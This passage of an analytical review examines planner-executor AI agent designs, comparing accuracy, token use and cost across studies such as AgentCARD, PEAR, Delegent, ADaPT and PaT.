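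The two sets of runs also differed in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The unplanned agents ran at 0.4 and the executors at 0, so an executor that succeeded once was more likely to do the same thing again. Five more unplanned runs at temperature 0 would have shown how much of the consistency came from the lower temperature.

The choice of tasks also biases the comparison. On tasks where the unplanned agents scored zero, planned agents could only do as well or better. On the 14 easy tasks, where planning could only match or lower the score, most planned agents kept a perfect score, but Qwen with narrative plans failed two tasks in all five runs. Zambrano and colleagues observed that executors given detailed plans sometimes looked for an exact word or section when a more flexible search would have worked. The paper does not report planned runs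 on the 209 tasks with mixed results, where most of the gains and losses would probably occur, so the net effect of planning across WebArena is unknown.

### Handing over a plan and enforcing it

A plan may also have little effect because the executor ignores it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tests this by comparing an agent with no plan, the same agent with a plan in its prompt, and a system in which ordinary software breaks up the plan and decides what the model works on next. It used three open-weight models and four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), and WebArena and Mind2Web (both sets of web tasks).

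Of the several kinds of enforced plan, the hierarchical kind most resembles a planner and an executor, because one model call splits the task into subgoals, hands them to workers and combines the results. The table shows the average success rate across the three models.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Hierarchical plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** | 36.2% | 39.1% | 71.8% |
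| **SWE-bench Verified** | 23.0% | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| **WebArena** | 36.8% | 37.1% | 43.7% |
| **Mind2Web** | 5.0% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Simply putting a plan in the prompt raised success by an average of only 0.7 points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with gains in six and losses in six. Enforcing a hierarchical plan raised success in ten of the 12 and nearly doubled average success on ALFWorld.

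The run records suggest that this is because agents often didn't follow their plans. On three of the benchmarks, agents with a plan in the prompt carried out all of its steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs. (The paper's abstract gives the low end as 22%, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench.) On ALFWorld, agents followed longer plans less often, keeping to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs and to plans of six or seven steps in 5% to 21%. These percentages are rough because they come from an automatic matcher that agreed only modestly with human judges. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the matcher scored 0.31 and 0.34 against two people, who scored 0.35 against each other.

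The quality of the plans seems to have mattered much less. A model rated plans for ALFWorld from 0 to 3, and the correlation between a plan's rating and the run's success never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek's plans scored 2.84 when added to the prompt of an ordinary executor, which succeeded 48% of the time. They scored slightly lower, at 2.72, in the hierarchical system, which succeeded about 85% of the time on the same runs. Either the judge could not recognize a good plan, or good plans were common but often executed badly.

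The three arrangements in the table had the same execution budget, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, they did not use the same number of tokens, because hierarchical plans generally needed more model calls, so repetition could again explain the difference. Repetition can raise success rates considerably. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, the hierarchical plan succeeded 84.0% of the time in a single run and 96.3% with three retries. The best single-run result, 91.8%, came from another arrangement, which gets a larger budget, executes several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result.

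That check covers only the choice among plans, but a rough calculation can extend it to the choice between planning and not planning. DeepSeek with no plan succeeded on 44% of ALFWorld tasks. If its attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time, nearly as often as one run with a hierarchical plan. Gemma with no plan succeeded 11% of the time, and three independent attempts would raise that to 30%, half of the 60% it reached with a hierarchical plan. Assuming independence also overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, so for Gemma at least, the hierarchical plan must have helped in a way that a few more attempts could not.

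### When people write the plan

The arithmetic at the start of this section had separate terms for the plan and its execution. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) comes close to holding the plan fixed. Its agents use no planner model and follow written business procedures from a benchmark called SOP-Bench, such as classifying dangerous goods or checking a customer's identity. In one condition, the agent gets the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server releases one instruction at a time and waits for a report before releasing the next, much as a planner hands out subtasks.

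Across 15,475 runs in 13 business areas, the effect of task splitting on accuracy depended on the model. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 9.6) in "grounded" accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the agent called at least half of the tools the procedure required. Its plain accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. About two-thirds of the grounded gain therefore came from answers that were already correct without splitting, but that the model had reached without calling enough of the required tools.

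Splitting the task lowered plain accuracy for the three larger models, by 2.5 points for DeepSeek V3.2, 3.8 for Kimi K2.5 and 4.7 for GLM 5, all more than chance would explain. Grounded accuracy barely changed for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 but fell 2.9 points for GLM 5. Splitting the task also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as leaving it whole.

A small model seems to have trouble finding its place in a long document, and the server does this for it. With the whole procedure in its prompt, Ministral called at least half of the required tools in 76% of runs. When the server gave it one instruction at a time, that rose to 95%. The larger models already reached 86% to 95% with the whole procedure, so they had less to gain from splitting, and they could no longer look ahead. The biggest losses were in tasks where the right action depends on a later branch of the procedure. Scores fell by 21.6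 points on average over the four models for classifying videos, and by 14.0 for one version of detecting referral abuse. Scores rose by 39.8 points for detecting falsified web traffic, where agents had often skipped the procedure.

Even a procedure written by experts can be wrong, and an executor that sees only one step at a time cannot correct it. In a customer service pilot, two instructions told the agent to check whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether the problem was already resolved. Agents escalated complaints they should have closed, and giving the instructions one at a time scored 14 points below giving the full prompt. Reversing the order of the checks cut the gap to 4 points. Schabert and Peters found defects like this by reading the records of the one-at-a-time runs, but they did not review the full-prompt runs in the same way, so the final procedures may suit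 step-by-step delivery slightly better.

Smaller pieces helped Ministral even when no model had to come up with them. That supports the first half of the case for splitting, but only for weaker executors. In an agent with a planner, the planner's mistakes also reduce accuracy, and this experiment mostly leaves them out.

### Equal token budgets

The best-known figure in favour of splitting comes from Anthropic's internal test of its research system, in which Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The gain is presumably relative, so a rise from 40% to 76%, for example, would count as a gain of about 90%.

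Anthropic illustrates the difference, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, with a request for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed. This task is unusually easy to split because looking up one company's directors doesn't require knowing another's, so an error about one company does not affect the rest of the list. In the question about Ignacio Esparza, by contrast, every subtask depends on the one before it.

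According to the passage Willison quotes, systems with several agents use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and single agents use about 4 times as many. The factor of 15 mentioned in many accounts of the system's token use is therefore relative to chats, and the factor relative to a single agent is a little under 4. This ratio is rough because people presumably bring different tasks to chats, agents and multi-agent systems. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports a later figure from Anthropic for equivalent tasks, which is 3 to 10 times the tokens of a single agent. The extra tokens come from copying context to several agents, from messages between them, and from summaries of finished work.

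The gain may come mainly from using more tokens. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* attributes the success of such systems mainly to using enough tokens on the problem. The Decoder reports that token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's tests. This correlation can't show how a single agent would have performed with the same number of tokens, but it makes that the obvious thing to test.

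A single agent that solves 40% of questions could make three attempts for less than the price of one run by the larger system. If the attempts were independent and something could reliably pick out a correct answer, it would solve 78%, compared with 76% in the example above. Neither condition holds in practice, so the real figure would be lower. But the 90.2% gain alone does not show that dividing the work used the tokens better than repeating it would have.

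Xia and colleagues' search experiments give another reason for doubt. Sub-agents raised GLM-4.7's average accuracy, but by less than trimming and summarizing a single agent's record did. Anthropic has also become more cautious. Its January 2026 guide describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems, then got equivalent results from a single agent with a better prompt (passage reproduced in panicdev, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, 2026). For teams that have already decided to use several agents, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work and watching where it falls short.

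## Which role needs the stronger model, and what does a mixed pair save?

Splitting a task can be worthwhile if it saves money, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. The executor does most of the reading, so a developer can use an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for reading. The saving is easy to calculate, but it is harder to know whether the executor should be the cheap model, because a weak executor ruins the result on some tasks and a weak planner ruins it on others.

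### The cost formula

Jiang and colleagues calculate the cost of a task by adding up the cost of each role. When a provider serves the model, a role costs

(fresh input tokens × fresh price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price),

where the token counts cover all the calls the role makes during the task. A model on the developer's own or rented graphics processors (GPUs) has no price per token. Its cost per task is the number of GPUs times the hourly price times the hours reserved, divided by the number of tasks finished in that time.

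OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Per million tokens, Astra costs $8 for fresh input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Sol costs a quarter as much in each category.

Suppose a planner splits a task into four subtasks and the executor takes ten steps on each. Every record starts at 1,000 tokens. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the executor's record, and each exchange adds 500 to the planner's. Both models write 200 tokens per call. The executor reads 220,000 tokens in total, 220 times as many as the planner writes.

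| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost on Astra | Cost on Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | 3,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | $0.067 | $0.017 |
| **Executor** | 40,000 | 180,000 | 8,000 | $0.712 | $0.178 |
| **Single agent, same 40 steps** | 40,000 | 780,000 | 8,000 | $0.952 | $0.238 |

With Astra in both roles, the task costs $0.779. Moving the executor to Sol cuts the cost by 69%, to $0.245, while moving the planner to Sol instead saves only 6%. But Sol working alone costs $0.238, slightly less than the mixed pair, so the pair is worth using only if Sol alone performs noticeably worse.

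On the same model, the executor uses 220 times as many tokens as the planner but costs only about 11 times as much, because most of the tokens it reads come from the cache. A cached token costs a hundredth as much as a written one.

These totals leave out hidden reasoning and tool fees, which could change them a good deal. Providers charge for hidden reasoning as output, so a planner that reasons for 2,000 tokens before each of its five calls would add $0.40 on Astra, more than the rest of the mixed pair's bill. Web searches cost $10 per 1,000 on OpenAI's price list from late September 2026, so 40 searches would add another $0.40. The same list includes GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10, $0.01 and $0.50 per million tokens. An executor on Luna would cost about one cent, and the planner would account for 87% of the $0.077 bill, so an even cheaper executor would save almost nothing.

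### Where coding agents spend their tokens

A low price per token does not guarantee a cheap executor, because a model that costs a quarter as much per token saves nothing if it uses four times as many tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all in the same single-agent software. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 tasks that every model solved, so longer attempts at tasks some models could not solve do not fully explain it. The less efficient models kept going back to the same files, and about half of their file actions were repeats.

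Input was the main expense, even with caching. Bai and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely and found that cached input cost more than any other kind of token in every phase of the work. In the example above, cached input accounts for only a tenth of the executor's cost, because the subtasks are short and OpenAI now charges a twentieth of the uncached price for it.

The cost of a task also varied between runs. The most expensive of four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in the extreme case 30 times as much. A saving measured on a few dozen tasks is therefore uncertain, even if the prices are exact. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while repeated viewing and editing of files increased sharply.

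If a planner could predict which subtasks will use the most tokens, it could assign them to the cheaper model. Bai and colleagues had models inspect each task and predict their own token use. The predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. Human ratings of difficulty were also weak predictors of token use, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

### Sixteen pairings on five kinds of task

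AgentCARD, the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues released in June 2026, tests which model should do which job. It covers five domains:

- general tool use (MCP-Atlas)
- queries to a clinical records system (MedAgentBench)
- questions about financial documents (FinanceBench)
- olympiad mathematics with Python (IMO-AnswerBench)
- software bugs (SWE-bench Lite)

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested all 16 planner-executor pairings of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.1. They also tested pairings that included open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS families, which they ran on rented GPUs.

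The plan is static, and the planner has to name the exact tool and arguments for every step. This leaves the executor no decisions, except that it may try something else when a call fails.

Jiang and colleagues conservatively estimate that, across benchmarks, the executor reads 200 times as many tokens as the planner writes. In the one run they describe in detail, on FinanceBench, the planner wrote 634 tokens per task and the executor read 239,071, or 377 times as many. The executor cost a median of 6.3 times as much as the planner, ranging from 2.1 times on MedAgentBench to 13.8 times on IMO-AnswerBench.

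#### Synergy

A mixed pair may score well simply because one of its models is good, so Jiang and colleagues compare it with a blend of the two same-model pairs that costs the same. Suppose model A in both roles costs 10 cents per task, model B in both roles costs 2 cents, and the mixed pair costs 4 cents. Sending a quarter of the tasks to the A pair and the rest to the B pair also costs 4 cents on average. The mixed pair's synergy is its accuracy minus the blend's accuracy. If the mixed pair costs less than both same-model pairs, or more than both, they compare it with whichever is closer in cost.

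The highest synergy, +44 points, came from SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax executing. This pair solved 76.2% of the tasks, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5.4 in both roles and 20.2% for MiniMax in both roles. The published synergy implies that the pair was compared with a blend of about one quarter GPT-5.4 and three quarters MiniMax, which would solve 32.2%.

Most of the 44 points therefore reflect how badly MiniMax did when it planned for itself. The mixed pair beat GPT-5.4 alone by eight points. The synergy is also +8 on a stricter test in the appendix, which compares a mixed pair with the best same-model pair from any of the four models at the same cost. On that test, the best result falls from +27.8 to +6.7 on MCP-Atlas and from +12.4 to +2.2 on MedAgentBench.

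At the other extreme, the pair with Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and GLM-5.1 as executor had a synergy of −36 on SWE-bench Lite. The pair solved 32.0% of the tasks, while each model solved at least 66% when it did both jobs. The +44 and −36 results come from different pairs, although the paper's introduction describes them as the two directions of a single pair. Reversing the +44 pair, so that MiniMax plans and GPT-5.4 executes, gives 48.1% accuracy and a synergy of −8.1.

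General ability does not explain these swings. GLM-5.1 solved 68.0% of the bugs with its own plans, 44.0% with GPT-5.4's and 32.0% with Claude's. It solved 72.0% with plans from GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that solved 8.1% when it did both jobs. Perhaps a very specific plan from a strong model hinders a capable executor, or perhaps some pairings failed for technical reasons. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but they are a good reason to test a pair before relying on it.

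Choosing a pair by testing on a sample seems to work reasonably well. Jiang and colleagues picked the best team on half of each benchmark and repeated this over five random splits. In four of the five domains, the team picked most often was also the best on the full benchmark. This is a somewhat easy test, since the full benchmark includes the half used to choose.

### Dividing the credit between the roles

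To find out which role limits accuracy, Jiang and colleagues replace a weak model with a stronger one in each role and split the resulting gain using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each role's share is the average of what its upgrade adds when the planner is upgraded first and when the executor is upgraded first.

With Qwen3.5-4B as both planner and executor, accuracy on FinanceBench is 28.7%. Upgrading only the planner to Qwen3.5-27B gives 20.0%, upgrading only the executor gives 60.0%, and upgrading both gives 57.3%. Upgrading the planner therefore lowers accuracy by 8.7 points if done first and by 2.7 if done second, an average change of −5.7. Upgrading the executor raises accuracy by 31.3 points if done first and by 37.3 if done second, an average change of +34.3. The two averages sum to 28.6 points, the total gain from upgrading both.

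Every FinanceBench score in the paper is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests the test used 150 questions. If so, each of these Shapley values has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and chance could explain the planner's loss but not the executor's gain. Jiang and colleagues report margins of 2 to 3 points on their accuracy scores, which they describe as 95% intervals over tasks. A 3-point margin around a score near 50% would require more than 1,000 questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

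MedAgentBench shows the opposite pattern. The same upgrade adds 29.0 points in the planner's role and 3.0 in the executor's. Each question depends mainly on choosing the right request to the records system, and a plan that names the exact request makes that choice for the executor. FinanceBench, by contrast, requires a long search through documents that the planner has not read. The next table gives the Shapley values, in points, for upgrading from a small to a large open-weight model and from MiniMax M2.7 to GLM-5.1.

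| Benchmark | Open-weight: planner | Open-weight: executor | MiniMax to GLM: planner | MiniMax to GLM: executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MedAgentBench** | +29.0 | +3.0 | +11.7 | +5.0 |
| **FinanceBench** | −5.7 | +34.3 | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| **MCP-Atlas** | −1.5 | +12.6 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| **IMO-AnswerBench** | −3.1 | +28.1 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| **SWE-bench Lite** | +20.0 | −0.5 | +25.3 | +22.6 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own bottleneck and that it stays the same whichever models a developer uses. The open-weight columns support the claim that bottlenecks differ by domain well. The evidence that they stay the same across models is weaker, because between MiniMax and GLM the two roles differ by only 1 to 7 points, which could easily be chance.

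A Shapley value can also hide an interaction between the planner and the executor. On SWE-bench Lite, upgrading the executor lowered accuracy by 8.4 points with the weak planner and raised it by 7.3 with the strong one, yet the executor's Shapley value was only −0.5.

### When the planner can look again

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. Its planners could inspect the state of the environment and replan after the executor had acted. The benchmark has 84 office and personal tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and each pair of models ran five times. The scores allow the same Shapley calculation for three pairs of models.

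| Weaker and stronger model | Weaker in both roles | Stronger planner only | Stronger executor only | Stronger in both roles | Credit to planner / executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini** | 57.7% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 70.2% | +17.8 / −5.3 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash** | 29.6% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 64.4% | +20.9 / +13.9 |
| **DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1** | 76.2% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% | −0.2 / +3.0 |

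The conclusion clearly holds for the GPT pair, where the small model was good enough to execute but not to plan. For Gemini, the planner mattered more, but a weak executor still lowered the score by 24 points under the better planner. DeepSeek's two models were so close that it hardly mattered which one planned and which one executed. A more expensive planner did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.9% when it filled both roles and 80.6% when Claude Opus 4.1 planned for it.

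As in AgentCARD, the plan names the tool and arguments for every step, which leaves few decisions to the executor. This may help a small executor in the same way that step-by-step delivery helped Ministral. These results are therefore evidence about planners that write very detailed instructions. A planner that hands over a broad subtask, as BrowseMaster's does, leaves more of the reasoning to the executor.

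The planner also needed a memory of earlier steps. With GPT-5 planning for GPT-5-nano, Dong and colleagues measured 75.1% accuracy when neither model had a memory, 85.8% when only the planner did, and 86.6% when both did. They take this to mean that the executor can do without a memory, but their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro planning for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit that less well. Accuracy there was 27.3% with no memory, 57.5% with memory for the planner only, and 79.6% when both models shared one, so some executors benefit from more context.

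### Using the strong model as a checker

A third option is to have the strong model check the plan before the executor starts. Jiang and colleagues tested this on MCP-Atlas with a verifier that looks for missing parts, steps the executor cannot carry out, and steps that depend on results no earlier step produces. The verifier approves the plan unless it finds a specific defect. The planner can revise the plan up to twice.

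With GLM-5.1 planning, GPT-5.4 verifying and MiniMax executing, accuracy was 83.8% at $0.039 per task. The best pair without a verifier, GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax executing, scored 80.4% at $0.042. The 3.4-point lead is small enough to be chance, especially as this was the best of several verified teams. The gain over GLM and MiniMax without a verifier was much larger, at 13.9 points, since that pair scored 69.9%.

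The verifier had to be a better planner than the model it checked to improve accuracy. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 75.3% when GLM-5.1 checked GPT-5.4's plans. When GPT-5.4 checked its own plans, accuracy stayed at 80.4% and the cost rose to $0.070. On FinanceBench, a Qwen3.5-27B verifier raised the accuracy of a MiniMax and GLM pair from 53.3% to 62.7% at about the same cost.

### Twelve times cheaper, or five?

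AgentCARD's most striking saving was on IMO-AnswerBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 planning for a self-hosted Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.6% and Claude in both roles scored 80.2%. The main text describes the mixed pair as 12 times cheaper, while a passage in the appendix puts it at roughly 5 times. The appendix also lists costs per task of $0.108 for the mixed pair and $1.283 for Claude in both roles, a ratio of 11.9, which matches the 12-fold figure.

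The pair's cost of $0.108 assumes busy GPUs, with 1,000 tasks running in parallel. Serving one task at a time makes the self-hosted executor 1.9 times as expensive. Even if the executor accounted for the whole $0.108, the pair would then cost $0.205, still about a sixth of Claude's cost.

The claim of equal accuracy is less certain. Many scores on this benchmark are multiples of 1/32, as they would be if those runs used 32 problems. A score of 80% on 32 problems has a standard error of 7 points, so the mixed pair could be noticeably better or worse than Claude alone.

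Part of the saving is available without a frontier model. GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.0% on these problems when it filled both roles. On FinanceBench, the most accurate team without a verifier was Qwen3.5-4B planning for Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 60.0% and cost less than a cent per task. Qwen3.5-27B in both roles scored within three points of that. Comparing a mixed pair only with the expensive model in both roles may therefore overstate the need for the pair.

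### Handing over the legwork

In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) tried a looser division of labour with newer models. The frontier model plans the task, decides what to delegate to a small model running on a local GPU, and writes the final code or answer. In coding tasks, the small model finds the relevant files, reproduces the bug and runs tests. In search tasks, it looks through the documents and returns an answer with its evidence and a confidence rating. Ordinary software then checks that each quotation appears in the cited document.

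This suits how coding agents spend their time. In the study by Bai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 47% of its steps exploring the code and validating the fix, neither of which requires changing the program.

The main experiments pair GPT-6.1 Sol with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same per token as GPT-6.2 Sol. DeepSWE, the hardest of the coding benchmarks, consists of long programming tasks.

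| Tasks | Solved by Sol alone | Solved with the small model | Frontier cost, relative to Sol alone | Total cost with the small model at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified (50)** | 46 | 46 | 44% | 57% |
| **SWE-bench Pro (75)** | 63 | 63 | 37% | 43% |
| **DeepSWE (50)** | 29 | 29 | 33% | 38% |
| **Search questions (694)** | 663 | 663 | 41% | not reported |

The headline savings of 67% for coding and 59% for search come from the DeepSWE and search rows. The identical scores are partly luck. With 175 coding tasks, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 8 or 9 points either way if the runs are independent, so a modest loss remains possible. The interval for search is about 2 points either way.

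In the coding runs, "Sol alone" worked inside Claude Code and started its own subagents on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks. Those subagents accounted for 53% of its cost. The coding comparison is therefore mostly between a same-model team and a mixed-model team, so it is a good test of mixing models but not of splitting tasks.

#### How much of the saving comes from the small model?

Gu and Lin also give the frontier model a short instruction. They explain that the model rereads the whole conversation at every step, and tell it to delegate investigation and testing, make code changes itself, ask for reports of at most 150 words and keep no separate task list. With this instruction and no small model, the cost on DeepSWE fell to 60% of the original. Adding the small model cut it to 33%, so Gu and Lin credit the instruction with about three fifths of the saving.

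The answer depends on which change is made first, however. Switching to the small model alone cut the cost to 55%, and adding the instruction cut it by another 22 points. Averaged over both orders (the Shapley value), the instruction accounts for 31 points of the saving and the small model for 36. Anyone who already uses subagents can get a large part of the benefit by changing the prompt.

The instruction also protects accuracy when the small model is very weak. MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop, solved none of the 30 DeepSWE tasks it tried alone. Using it as a subagent without the instruction reduced the number of tasks the team solved from 29 to 22. With the instruction, the team solved all 30 at 34% of Sol's original cost. A model too weak to fix a bug can apparently still handle a subtask such as finding a function.

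#### What the frontier-cost measure leaves out

Frontier cost includes only what the large model's provider charges. For coding, Gu and Lin also price Qwen3.8 at a hosting company's rates, which reduces the saving only slightly. They have no such figure for search because they did not record the small model's tokens there.

Omitting the small model's cost matters because that model made an average of 194 calls per search question. Delegation cut the frontier model's cost from 9.1 cents to 3.7 cents per question, so the saving disappears if each small-model call costs more than 0.028 cents. In the coding runs, calls to the same model cost between 0.09 and 0.12 cents. Search calls should be cheaper, since the small model answered without reasoning first, but they would need to cost less than about a third as much for the pair to save anything at API prices. The 59% saving is real for someone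 who can run the small model on an idle GPU, but someone who pays for its calls could spend more than with the frontier model alone.

A GPU that serves one task at a time is expensive too. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with delegation and 25 minutes without. Reserving an Nvidia H100 for 38 minutes costs $1.18 at the rate Jiang and colleagues use, $1.87 an hour. That is most of the $1.41 that delegation saves on Sol's tokens. Sharing the GPU among several tasks, as Gu and Lin did, considerably reduces the cost per task.

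The saving also depends on how the frontier model works. Sol edits, tests and fixes in a long loop, taking 84 turns on a typical DeepSWE task, and the small model can do much of that work. Claude Opus 5.5 plans first and takes 18 turns, so it has less to delegate, and delegation reduced its cost only to 69% of the cost of working alone. Delegation also saves less on short tasks. When Sol alone needed fewer than 25 calls, delegation reduced the cost to about 60% and made 11% of those tasks more expensive.

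### Cheap scouts for a strong lead

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), the cheap models called "planners" gather information for a strong lead agent, which is close to what Delegent's small model does. The lead divides the task and decides what to do with their findings, so it is the planner in the usual sense, and the cheap models are executors. The study therefore doesn't support the opposite arrangement, in which cheap models plan and strong ones write the code, despite its use of the word "planners".

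Teams of only strong agents did better than a single agent but cost 3 to 7 times as much. A strong lead with cheap information-gatherers achieved 47.5% of that improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost, or about 3.4 times as much improvement per additional dollar as the all-strong teams. Gu and Lin sought the same accuracy for less money, while this study sought higher accuracy for more, but both found that cheap models are most useful for gathering information. In both designs the expensive model leads from the start, whereas PaT's mixed pairs and Anthropic's advisor tool let a cheaper model start the work and turn to a stronger one later.

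## Is it better to plan first, or only after an attempt has failed?

An agent that plans only after a failure doesn't plan for tasks it can complete without a plan, but it uses tokens on failed attempts. This usually costs less than planning first when most first attempts succeed, provided the agent can tell when one has failed.

### ADaPT splits only what fails

*ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) plans only after an attempt has failed. Its executor first tries the whole task in an ordinary ReAct loop, up to a step limit, and reports "task completed" or "task failed". If the task failed, the planner writes a short plan, usually of three to five subtasks. The executor tries each subtask, and the planner splits any that fail, down to a preset depth.

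Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. If the executor fails, the planner splits the task into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. The planner has no advance information about whether the mug is in plain sight or at the back of a cabinet. If the executor fails to find one, the planner splits only that subtask, into looking on the countertop and looking in the cabinet. The planner joins subtasks with AND if all of them have to succeed, or with OR if one success is enough. It joins these two with OR, so the agent skips the cabinet if it finds a mug on the countertop.

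Prasad and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated shop), and TextCraft (a text game in which the agent makes objects from Minecraft recipes). The table shows success rates.

| | Executor alone | Static plan first | Repeat the whole task | Repeat with notes on the failure | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** | 43.3% | 43.3% | 47.8% | 57.5% | 71.6% |
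| **WebShop** | 32% | 17% | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| **TextCraft** | 19% | 27% | 15% | 32% | 52% |

Planning first did no better than the executor alone on ALFWorld and nearly halved the success rate on WebShop. ADaPT made about as many model calls as the two methods that repeat the whole task, so extra computation does not explain its lead over them. The executor alone and the plan-first agent often made fewer calls than ADaPT.

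However, the two agents differed in more than when they planned. The plan-first agent had to keep its original plan, while ADaPT could split a failed subtask again. Success rose on all three sets of tasks each time Prasad and colleagues allowed another level of splitting, so some of ADaPT's advantage comes from the extra levels. A plan-first agent that could also split failed subtasks might have succeeded as often.

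ADaPT greatly improved the success rates of weak executors. On a practice set of ALFWorld tasks, the success rate of an executor that had seen examples of only the most basic skills rose from 3.3% to 41.7%. Llama 2 70B's rose from 20.4% to 43.3% with GPT-3.5 as its planner. These models are long obsolete, but later methods also attempt the task first and plan only after a failure.

### How PaT decides when to plan

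ADaPT relies on the executor to report its own failures. For programming tasks, an agent can run the code instead. Yoon, Lee and colleagues, in *PaT*, use this as the trigger in a 2026 method called Planning-after-Trial. (They call the model that writes the code the "generator", and use "executor" for the software that runs the tests.) The method works as follows:

1. The executor writes five candidate programs, with the temperature set high so that they differ.
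2. A model writes tests for the problem, and the software adds any examples from the problem statement. There are 6.7 generated tests per problem on average.
3. If any candidate passes every test, the agent returns it and stops.
4. If all five fail, the planner rewrites the main function so that it calls smaller helper functions, and describes what each helper should do without writing it.
5. Each helper is a subtask and goes through the same procedure from the first step, with at most three levels of splitting.
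6. The software puts the finished helpers together with the main function and runs the original tests again. If the program passes them all, the agent returns it.
7. If the program passes more tests than the previous version, the planner tries again, with the finished helpers available for reuse. If the number has not risen, the agent returns the previous version.

The example in PaT's planning prompt is a function that sums the prime factors two numbers share. The planner writes a main function that calls two helpers, one to list a number's prime factors and one to find the items two lists have in common.

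A good plan can still fail if a helper function is wrong. Another of PaT's prompts includes sample code that is meant to list a number's prime factors but misses some. Given 14, it returns 2 but not 7. With that helper, the program would find no common factor of 14 and 21, and a test with those numbers would catch the error.

Suppose the best first candidate passes four of seven tests. The planner splits the problem, and the new program passes five. The planner tries once more, and the result again passes five, so the agent stops and returns the first program that passed five.

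This stopping rule matters because models often write faulty tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the share of problems with no faulty tests ranged from 55.7% to 70.3%, depending on the model. A correct program can fail a faulty test, which triggers unnecessary planning, but the agent still returns the correct program unless the new one passes more tests.

### PaT against FunCoder

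FunCoder, the main competing method in these experiments, plans first. Its planner reads every problem and can split it into helper functions if it looks too hard to solve in one piece. FunCoder then writes ten versions of each function and keeps the one whose outputs agree best with those of the others.

Yoon and colleagues compared the two methods on basic problems from HumanEval and a similar set called MBPP, and on 500 harder problems from programming competitions. One model filled both roles in each run. The table gives the share of problems solved and then the cost as a multiple of that of one direct attempt by the same model.

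| Model | FunCoder, basic | PaT, basic | FunCoder, hard | PaT, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 4B** | 81.2% / 8.3 | 83.1% / 4.9 | 29.0% / 13.0 | 34.2% / 17.9 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 83.8% / 9.4 | 85.6% / 5.0 | 35.0% / 8.6 | 37.8% / 7.0 |
| **Qwen3 14B** | 84.8% / 8.8 | 86.2% / 4.9 | 41.8% / 9.0 | 43.0% / 6.5 |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 87.7% / 8.9 | 88.4% / 5.1 | 42.4% / 7.9 | 43.0% / 6.0 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 71.5% / 8.1 | 73.3% / 5.3 | 11.8% / 5.5 | 15.0% / 8.4 |
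| **DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite** | 83.6% / 8.8 | 84.2% / 6.0 | 32.4% / 8.7 | 33.6% / 7.7 |

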